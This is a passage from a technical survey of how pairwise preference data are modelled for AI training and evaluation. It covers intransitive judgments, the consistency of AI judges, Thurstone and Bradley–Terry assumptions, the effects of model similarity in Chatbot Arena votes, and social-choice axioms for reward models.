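Later researchers questioned whether the circles were evidence of intransitive preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of the eight participants. A circle can also appear in a person's total choices if they have a transitive ranking at every moment but change rankings between sessions, just as a group of consistent voters can produce a circular majority. Someone who switches evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Switching can't make these three shares average more than two thirds, so stronger circles would need another explanation. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied tests based on such limits to choices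 between gambles and found that most people's answers were compatible with changing but transitive preferences.

Singh and Davidov still consider intransitivity a recurring finding, and cite newer experiments alongside Tversky's. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, most of which assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment will usually find none. Toyoda's test instead assumes a violation until the data rule it out. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 judgments of every pair, far more than anyone could ask of one person reading chatbot answers.

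### People judging AI responses

Ordinary preference data can't show whether human preferences form circles, because detecting a circle takes three comparisons among the same three responses, and most responses appear in only one comparison. Some developers have annotators rank several responses and then convert the ranking into pairs, but a ranking can't contain a circle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

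The study by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, comes closest to testing this assumption directly. They had 20 graduate students compare all 15 pairs among six AI answers to each of 50 questions, then calculated how many judgments would have to change for the judgments on each question to fit a single ranking. The average was 2.2 per question when the answers came from six models of varying ability and 6.5 when all six came from one model.

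These figures mostly measure disagreement between two people judging the same pair, rather than circles. Two different students judged each pair, one in each order. Whenever they disagreed, at least one judgment had to change, whether or not there was a circle. On the harder questions they disagreed on 33% of pairs, which accounts for 5.0 of the 6.5 changes. On the easier ones, disagreement accounts for nearly all the changes. The rest could come from circles or from other differences between judges, because no one person judged a full set of pairs.

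Random inconsistency would also produce circles. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if each answer matched the person's underlying preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With this much noise, a person with a transitive ranking would form a circle in 16% of sets of three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The calculation is rough because it assumes equal noise for every pair, while the same study found that people repeated 74% of their "much better" judgments and only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. Still, finding circles in 15% of sets would be no reason to give up on a single scale.

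Evidence from other kinds of text is mildly reassuring. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) had crowd workers judge which of two documents was more relevant to a search. The pooled judgments were transitive when workers had to pick one, but not when they could call the documents equal, probably because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Relevance to a search is a much narrower attribute than "better", though.

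### AI judges

AI models now do much of the judging, and they can compare every possible pair without getting bored. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025), and Jahan and colleagues all measured how often an AI judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did the same for JEV, an automated judge, on political science data.

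| AI judge | Sets of three that form a circle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4% to 8% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21% to 23% | Xu and colleagues |

The rows cover different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to the 25% that coin tossing would give, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell the answers apart.

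An average can hide a few very bad cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The typical document had no circular sets of three, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 sets (30%) were circular. Random answers would have produced about 14, and the maximum possible with eight items is 20.

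JEV's results also show that a judge's choices can be almost free of circles and still not fit a single scale. Weak transitivity held in 98% of the sets tested, but strong transitivity held in only 80%. Some of the failures of strong transitivity may be trivial, because JEV's confidence was above 95% for many choices, and a share of 97% counts as a failure where strong transitivity requires 98%.

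In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around one ordering could explain such failures. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items on each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, strong transitivity failed more often than noise could explain, even when they held the wording and order of the question fixed. They propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings, like Regenwetter's gamblers. A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did.

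Their explanation is that the models have absorbed the conflicting values of many people. That may be right for jokes and moral dilemmas, but it can't explain the result for the task of saying which of two cities has more people. That question names a single attribute and has a correct answer, yet OLMo 3 7B behaved as if it had almost five orderings. One very ambiguous item can also break strong transitivity, even on a single Thurstone scale, if the dispersions are unequal.

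Shifting criteria are a more ordinary cause of inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers that an AI judge had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then reversed its verdict in about 35% of pairs, compared with 9% when it scored each answer separately. Comparing answers side by side seems to make their differences matter more. Feng and colleagues had a model write its own criteria for each question before judging any answers. This cut the number of judgments that needed changing by 11%, so shifting criteria explain some of the inconsistency but probably not most of it.

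### Models with more than one number

One remedy is to give each item several scores. *CrowDEA* (Baba, Li and Kashima, 2020) does this for problems much like those in a wiki survey, such as how to get people to team meetings on time. It gives each idea scores on several dimensions and each judge a personal set of weights, and fits both to the comparisons. It returns the "frontier ideas", those that come first under at least one set of weights, rather than a ranking. In the example above, all three responses would be on the frontier, since A is the most accurate, B the briefest and C the warmest.

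This handles judges who weigh qualities differently, but each judge's weights are still fixed, so no judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about reward models that combine several scores in one weighted sum, which is again a single scale.

To represent a circle, a model has to score the pair instead of each response. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers. In the smallest version, response x has two numbers, x1 and x2, and its advantage over response y is:

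s(x, y) = x1y2 − x2y1

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of the advantage. If the second number is 1 for every response, the advantage is x1 − y1, which is Bradley–Terry. If both numbers can vary, let A = (2, 0), B = (−1, −1.73) and C = (−1, 1.73), three points evenly spaced around a circle. B's advantage over A, C's over B and A's over C are then all 3.46, which the logistic function converts to a 97% chance of winning.

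The test data show that such models can learn circles, but not that people produce them, because the researchers created the circles themselves. They took responses already rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and used a different quality to decide each pair. The extra flexibility also requires more data. Six responses form 15 pairs, which a single scale describes with 5 gaps, so a model that allows circles needs 10 more numbers to describe them. Preference data with one comparison per response can't determine those 10 numbers without extrapolating from other prompts.

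### Training without a score

If responses have no overall score, a developer needs another goal for training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) borrows one from game theory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two stages that parallel those of RLHF:

1. The developer trains a preference model on human comparisons. It takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person would prefer one to the other.
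2. The developer looks for a language model whose responses no rival model could beat more than half the time, on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose the language model answers the prompt in our example with A 80% of the time and with B and C 10% each. Ordinary RLHF would not change these proportions, because the three scores are equal. A rival model that always wrote B would then win 85% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. At equilibrium, the model writes each response a third of the time. Any response then beats one of the three, loses to one and ties with itself, so no rival can do better than 50%. But the 2023 method also penalizes departures from the original model, so the result would fall somewhere between the two mixtures.

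To find the equilibrium, the language model competes against a blend of its current and original versions. The researchers tested this on text summarization. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the simpler approach of having a model play against itself may be unstable, and added a step that stabilizes it.

Nash learning also differs from RLHF when there are no circles. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium without a penalty is to always write that response, even if another has a higher average win rate and so a higher Bradley–Terry score. When there is a circle, the method gives users different answers at random. Choosing at random makes sense in a game against an opponent, but a user who wants an accurate answer gains little from a one-in-three chance of getting it.

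### Is one scale good enough?

Practitioners mostly consider a single scale good enough. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Averaging also removes many circular preferences. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 AI models over a whole set of instructions, they found no circular preferences among the models. Ranking the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to all the pairings gave a 96.4% rank correlation with the ranking from human votes, versus 95.0% when every model was compared with one fixed opponent.

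Circles are also less worrying if they occur only among responses of nearly equal quality, because getting the order of those responses wrong does little harm. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that if a single evenly spaced scale were correct, nearly all circles would involve close neighbors, because noise rarely reverses a wide gap. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. GPT-4-Turbo's circles were most common when the three models were about equally good, and when JEV was more than 95% sure of a choice, swapping the order of the two items never changed it.

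Averaging over many instructions helps to rank AI models, but a reward model has to score individual responses to a single prompt. In RLHF those responses usually come from the same language model, so most of them are close in quality. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges were about three times as inconsistent when all six answers came from one model, although most of that inconsistency came from judges changing their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

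Two responses can also have equal scores for different reasons. They may be nearly identical, in which case a single scale loses nothing by treating them as equal. Or they may differ a great deal in ways that cancel out, like A and C, which have the same score although A is one point more accurate and C is two points warmer. Training on the score then doesn't favor either response, so the language model's balance between accuracy and warmth depends on its earlier training and other influences.

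## The assumption that similarity and ambiguity do not matter

Case V of Thurstone's law gives every item the same discriminal dispersion σ, however ambiguous the item is, and sets the correlation r between the impressions of two items to zero. The Bradley–Terry formula does not include σ or r.

Suppose one chatbot answer is truly 0.5 units better than another. The table shows how often judges would choose the better answer under Thurstone's full equation, and the gap we would calculate from their choices using Case V.

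| Situation | Better answer wins | Gap inferred by Case V |
|---|---|---|
| Both dispersions are 1 and r is 0 | 64% | 0.50 |
| r is 0.75 | 76% | 1.00 |
| r is −0.5 | 61% | 0.41 |
| r is 0, but one answer has a dispersion of 3 | 56% | 0.22 |

When the impressions of two answers have a correlation r of 0.75, they share most of their variation, which cancels out in the comparison. Judges then pick the better answer more reliably, and Case V estimates the gap between the answers at twice its true size. An ambiguous answer makes judges less reliable, and Case V estimates the gap at less than half its true size.

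Thurstone expected a judge's generous mood to make the correlation r positive and contrast between the items to make it negative. He suspected that contrast is weakest when the items have noticeable attributes besides the one being judged, but he had no experiment to confirm it.

A mood does little damage to a scale if it gives every pair the same r, because it stretches every gap by the same factor and keeps their proportions the same. The scale can make wrong predictions when r differs from pair to pair, as we should expect if some items resemble each other. Suppose an old chatbot and a rival company's chatbot are equally good, and a new version of the old one is 0.5 units better than both. Judges choose the new version over the rival 64% of the time and split evenly between the rival and the old version, so a single scale predicts that the new version will beat the old one 64% of the time.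 If the impressions of the two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the new version will win 76% of the time.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu criticized it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example involved two recordings of the same piece of music, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues recount in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), and later writers replaced the recordings with buses.

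Blavatskyy (2023) gives the usual example of why similarity matters. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The town adds a red bus, identical except for its color. The drivers have no reason to switch, so the car keeps its 50% and the two buses get 25% each. Luce's rule keeps the car and the blue bus at even odds, which gives each of the three options a third.

This problem appears only when people choose among all three options. Each of the three pairs splits 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairwise choices perfectly with three equal scores.

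*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in Thurstone's model with correlations, infinitely many combinations of average liking and correlation lead to the same choices between pairs for any three or more options. Asking people to pick the best of three removes this ambiguity. If people like three options equally on average and their impressions of two of them have a correlation of 0.75, the third option wins 42% of three-way choices, although every pair splits evenly. Without the correlation, it would win 33%.

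A test on pairs can therefore show whether the odds multiply along a chain, as they must if each item has one score. It can't test the axiom itself, which RLHF also relies on.

### Chatbot Arena's one-score rule

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site gives each model one Bradley–Terry score, and any two scores predict how often one model should beat the other. Bakshi and colleagues tested these predictions on 1.8 million votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, and again on 135,634 votes for 53 models from 2025.

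Since votes alone can't show which pairs have correlated impressions, they brought in outside information. Before looking at any votes, they labeled pairs of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier k:

log-odds that i beats j = k(si − sj)

Here si and sj are the two models' scores, and k is 1 for unrelated pairs. A multiplier above 1 means the votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. The last column shows the correlation that would produce the older votes' multiplier in Thurstone's model, if unrelated models have a correlation of zero.

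| Pair of models | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Two sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

As the theory predicts, voters separate close relatives more sharply than the scores imply. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes, not counting ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The 2025 evidence is weaker because none of its three multipliers is clearly above 1 on its own, although together they are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

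The Arena shows new models frequently just after their release, so changes in the voters or the prompts could have produced the effect. But dropping each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64, and unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more, because the main analysis leaves them out and voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models. If each tie counts as half a win, the multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The version estimate also rests on only 17 pairs of models.

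To see whether similarity explains the effect, Bakshi and colleagues compared two models' answers by wording, meaning, style and length. They measured similarity in wording with a score that gives more weight to rare words, in meaning with numerical representations of the text, and in style by counting features such as headings and bullet points. For each pair of models, they averaged each measure over all the votes.

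In the 2025 data, similarity of wording was a good predictor of how lopsided the votes were, and the family labels added almost nothing beyond it. In the 2024 data, similarity of style was the best predictor, and the labels still added information. In both datasets, similarity of wording or style mattered more than similarity of meaning. Votes were less lopsided when the two answers differed a lot in length, as the theory would suggest.

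The Arena votes can't show whether this happens within each judgment or between people. A voter may compare two similar answers on the few details that differ. Or some voters may like one company's chatty manner while others dislike it, which adds noise when its models face rivals but cancels out when they face each other. Thurstone's Case II would treat both as a correlation.

The family multipliers barely change the leaderboard. In the older data, the average score moved by 2.2 points and the largest change was 8 points, enough to turn an even contest into about 51–49. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. A similarity-based correction moved some scores in the 2025 data by up to 21 points.

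The effect matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one. On votes not used in the fitting, the ordinary scores made the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Bakshi and colleagues' correction roughly halved this error, but it improved predictions mainly by handling ties better, and when they applied it to newer models, its benefit for win rates was too small to confirm. The company can avoid the problem by collecting votes that compare the two models directly. In their simulations, 1,000 direct votes between two related models estimated the win rate with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, the error was 3 points after 1,000 votes and still 2.7 points after 3,000, because the ordinary scores remained biased.

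A reward model scores a response to one prompt, while the Arena scores a model across many prompts, so the result may not carry over. But the two responses in an RLHF comparison often come from the same model, which makes them as closely related as possible. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. The multiplier for two summaries by the same model was 1.17, but it fell to 1.02 and 1.08 when they analyzed the two halves of the data separately. They consider the question open.

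### Three answers at once

The Arena shows only two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues used AI judges to test the axiom. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four AI judges chose the best of three answers. In some sets, two answers came from related models and the third from an unrelated one. In others, the researchers replaced one of the related models with an unrelated model of about the same strength. Under Luce's axiom, this swap should not change the odds between the two models that stayed.

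The outsider's odds were about 10% higher when both related models were present, so a near-copy does take votes mostly from the model it resembles. This effect is much weaker than in the bus example, where the odds double. It shrank to about 3% when choices were compared within each prompt, and was then clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the overall effect may therefore arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

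The evidence from people is weaker. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen, ratings of two versions of one model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Correlated impressions would produce this pattern. But people's choices showed a clear red-bus effect for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### A separate scale for each pair

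A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the noise in every pair from the votes. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted Thurstone's dispersions and correlations to 1.37 million Arena comparisons. The top chatbots kept their places in every variant of the model, while the lower ones changed rank. Including the correlations changed the ranking more than the treatment of ties did. However, Bakshi and colleagues found that such a flexible model hardly improved predictions of new votes, and made them worse for pairs of chatbots that had not been compared in the training data. The family labels helped because they added information that was not in the votes.

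*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also gives each pair its own scale, but does so because judges have limited attention. Xing multiplies the true gap between two answers by the attention judges give to the difference. A 50–50 split can then mean that the answers are equally good or that one has a serious fault few judges notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap.

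Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first in a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. Judges choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, but C's faults are harder to notice next to A, so they choose A over C only 60% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But when judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins. In 100 judgments of each pair, B wins 128 times and A wins 120, so the model puts B first.

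Xing also tested whether a single score per model could explain 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models. Circular patterns, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). This is good evidence against the one-score rule, but the misfit is small, and Xing accepts that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause it.

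Xing expects limited attention to make votes closer when a difference is hard to detect, whereas Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies are more lopsided. Both could be right, since near-copies differ in few places and those differences may be easy to spot. A subtle error in one of two long, unrelated answers is much easier to miss.

Response times might help to separate small gaps from hidden ones. Xing analyzed 31,854 judgments by 25 people of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the gap. These human data give some support to Kaufmann and colleagues' idea of inferring the strength of a preference from response speed. But a judge who overlooks a hidden error may also answer quickly, so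 speed may fail in the cases that worry Xing most.

### Ambiguous prompts

Thurstone attached σ to the item, as with the beautiful but unusual handwriting. In AI preference data, the ambiguity is often in the prompt. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response, the chatbot introduces itself as a server, and in the other, it shows the line where a real server would wait for a command. Annotators can disagree because they interpret the request differently.

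Across two datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of response pairs. In the samples they examined by hand, an underspecified task contributed to about a fifth of these disagreements. Ambiguous prompts therefore contribute to disagreement on roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to such cases by dividing the score gap by a noise level for each prompt. The sympathetic response to the user panicking about a presentation scored 1.5 and the curt one 0.3, so the ordinary model predicted that annotators would choose the sympathetic one 77% of the time. If the prompt is three times as noisy as usual, the extended model predicts only 60%. Fitting a model with equal noise to that 60% would give a gap of 0.4 instead of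 1.2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. If a developer wants to please as many users as possible, a weak push toward the sympathetic response is reasonable, since 40% prefer the other one. If the score is supposed to measure how much better the sympathetic response is on average, the push is only a third as strong as it should be.

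In practice, the gap between the two responses' rewards often doesn't shrink enough. Developers usually reduce several annotators' labels to the majority choice, which erases the disagreement before training. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model this way on one of their datasets. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning on average, and when most called a tie, it still gave 66%. Training on every individual label reduced these figures to 67% and 58%. With either method, the gaps were similar for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs on which they agreed.

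Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, which were better at telling divisive pairs from pairs people agreed on. Fang and colleagues' model predicts an average score and a dispersion for each response, much like Thurstone's Case III. But the choices don't determine the unit of measurement, because tripling every score and dispersion leaves the predictions unchanged. Thurstone needed only one unit for a whole scale, but in RLHF each prompt needs its own, because no comparisons link different prompts.

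Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether it passes a low standard of quality and one for whether it passes a high standard. These labels are in effect coarse ratings, the format that paired comparisons were supposed to replace. In the experiments, AI models assigned the labels.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't determine a prompt's noise level, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. They therefore train a small network to estimate the noise from the prompt's text, using annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was. Language models trained with their full method beat ordinary DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons judged by a reward model. The method also uses the strength of each preference directly and adjusts for response length, so these figures don't show how much the noise estimates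 contributed.

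## The assumption that judges share one ordering

A 60–40 split between two answers can arise because every judge is unsure or because judges have firm but opposing preferences. If each judge compares the pair only once, the pooled data look the same in both cases, which is why Thurstone warned against pooling groups divided by prejudice.

When judges waver around a shared opinion, more judgments bring the score closer to that opinion. But if they hold different opinions, the score is the result of an election, and the fitting procedure determines the voting rule.

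*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the date, the instructions the judge received, or the judge's own wavering. If hidden context adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the value of each item, the result is Thurstone's Case V. A theorem about hidden context therefore covers both wavering by one judge and disagreement between judges.

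### When the majority's favorite comes second

Suppose 55% of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Nobody wavers.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 0.225 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, and the majority preferences contain no cycle. But if we pool an equal number of judgments of each pair and fit a Bradley–Terry model, the model ranks B first. With C's score fixed at 0, A scores 0.99 and B scores 1.52. The model predicts that B will beat A 63% of the time, but B wins only 45%.

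This happens because the fit has to match each response's total wins, and B never loses to C. Collecting more judgments wouldn't help, because the percentages in the table are already exact.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

The average win rate is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit puts items in the order of their Borda counts, no matter how the judges disagree. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each item that can take any value.

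Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof:

1. At the best fit, each item's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. This is the point at which Zermelo's procedure stops.
2. Imagine a newcomer with score t that meets every item. Raising t improves its chances against each opponent, so its predicted average win rate always rises with t.
3. Count a comparison of an item with itself as a tie. Every item then meets the same opponents as the newcomer, so an item with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

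Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all knew the equality in step 1, but they assumed that the judgments followed the model. The proof doesn't depend on that assumption, so the equality holds even when no set of scores fits the judgments well.

Developers often add a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that an item's actual average win rate then equals its predicted one plus a small multiple of its score. Both the predicted rate and the added term rise with the score, so ranking items by score still gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

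All Our Ideas openly reports nearly the same quantity, which it calls an idea's score. With 100 votes on each pair in the example, the website's quick formula would score B at 72, A at 55 and C at 23. Officials reading these scores can find out that they are averages over all the other ideas, but nothing about a reward of 1.52 suggests any averaging.

RLHF data don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because most responses appear in only one comparison and the network ties their scores together. Many developers also reduce several annotators' labels to the majority choice, which changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these majority choices ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat by majority (the Copeland rule). A beats both of its rivals, so it would come first. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on a step that looks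 like data cleaning.

Under the Borda count, judges can also gain by lying. If all of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The danger is probably small with paid annotators who label random pairs, and greater when a company trains on feedback from its users, who may want to influence the result.

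### How much people care

The Borda count records how often people prefer a response, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers, most of whom have high incomes, which answers are more helpful. The high-income customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of customers each lose 1 unit of value from an answer about the grant and the other 20% each gain 10. The average customer gains 1.2 units, but the answer loses 80% of its comparisons.

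The Borda count in effect replaces the value a judge places on a response with a percentile, the share of all responses that the judge values less. It therefore treats a response that would change one student's life the same as a response that another student finds slightly better than the rest, if each is at the top of that student's list. This is a fault in the Pell Grant example, but it can also be a safeguard because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

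Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average value give the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, as in Case V. Without that condition, the two orders can differ even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two judges, two responses and unlimited data, no algorithm can always recover the judges' average reward. Suppose response A wins 60% of the judgments. Each judge might give A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Or one judge might prefer A by 10 and the other prefer B by 1.39, which would give A almost exactly the same share of wins but an average gap of 4.3 instead of 0.41. The gap of 10 could be far larger without visibly changing the data.

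### Overruling everyone

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, evaluates voting rules by principles called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Unanimity** (also known as Pareto optimality): if every judge prefers one response to another, the first must get the higher reward.
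- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must produce that ranking.

If each response could have any score, a Bradley–Terry fit would satisfy unanimity, because a response that every judge prefers to another has a higher Borda count. It would still violate majority consistency, as it does when it ranks B above A.

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't set each score freely. Ge and colleagues study a simple case in which the reward and each judge's own scoring are weighted sums of features. They prove that a broad family of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can then violate both axioms.

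In their counterexample to unanimity, the two features can be read as detail and warmth. A majority of judges like both equally. The rest want less detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

The majority ranks these X, Y, Z and the minority ranks them Z, Y, X. The judges split in the same proportion on every pair, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Detail also falls in even steps from X to Z, but warmth doesn't, so the fit gives detail a positive weight and warmth none.

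We can add a near-copy of each response, making the copy of Z a little less detailed than Z and warmer by a larger amount. All the judges prefer this copy to Z, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. But the reward model scores it lower than Z, because the copy is less detailed and warmth adds almost nothing to the score.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When judges disagree, large weights make some of their choices very improbable, which raises the loss, so the fitted weights stay small. The fit uses these small weights mainly to get the frequent comparisons and the big differences right. Z and its copy differ so little that ranking them wrongly hardly changes the loss. The same failure can occur with a single judge if the developer caps the size of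 the weights.

More flexible reward models can still have this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their examples don't show that violations are common or that they would occur in a large network.

Choosing the comparisons carefully may help. Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity for linear rewards in an idealized setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of feature space equally often, though majority consistency can still fail. They are mainly interested in training on principles, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness acting as three judges. Unanimity is more useful with three principles, which will often agree, than with thousands of people, who rarely will.

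Ge and colleagues propose a different voting rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that this rule returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference.

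Nasipuri and colleagues calculate the smallest total correction to a linear reward's scores that makes them satisfy the axioms. Suppose length is the only feature, and three responses have lengths of 1, 2 and 3. A linear reward can favor long responses or short ones, but it can't put the middle one first. If the reward equals length, adding 1.001 to the middle response's score puts it first. In the worst case, for a fixed minimum gap between scores, the total correction grows with the square of the number of responses.

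A developer can't apply these corrections to responses that don't exist yet, so Nasipuri and colleagues also designed a version that reduces the errors that remain without them. They tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, which used AI to help groups find common ground. In each round, five people ranked four AI-written statements. The ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.5% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 1.4% for the new method. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 2.2% and 0.4%.

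Most of the improvement is therefore in following majorities, which a Bradley–Terry fit isn't designed to do. The 2.2% suggests that violations of unanimity happen in realistic data but are fairly rare. The researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they used for fitting, so the test doesn't show how well either method would rank new statements.

### Near-copies change the result

In the example with A, B and C, every judge ranks C just below B, as if C were a slightly worse version of B. If the data included only A and B, A would come first, with 55% of the judgments. If the language model then wrote C, B's average win rate would rise from 0.45 to 0.725, and B would overtake A without any judge changing their mind.

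Copies can also lower the rank of the item copied. If the data included nine versions of B that judges couldn't tell apart, each version would win half of its comparisons with the other eight. Its average win rate would fall to 0.545, and A would come first again.

Language models often produce near-copies by rewording an explanation or changing its order. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions of an answer in a dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses as well as on human preferences. The owner of a wiki survey can reject duplicates, as New York's did. Exact duplicates are also easy to remove from AI responses, but deciding when two paraphrases are the same answer is harder.

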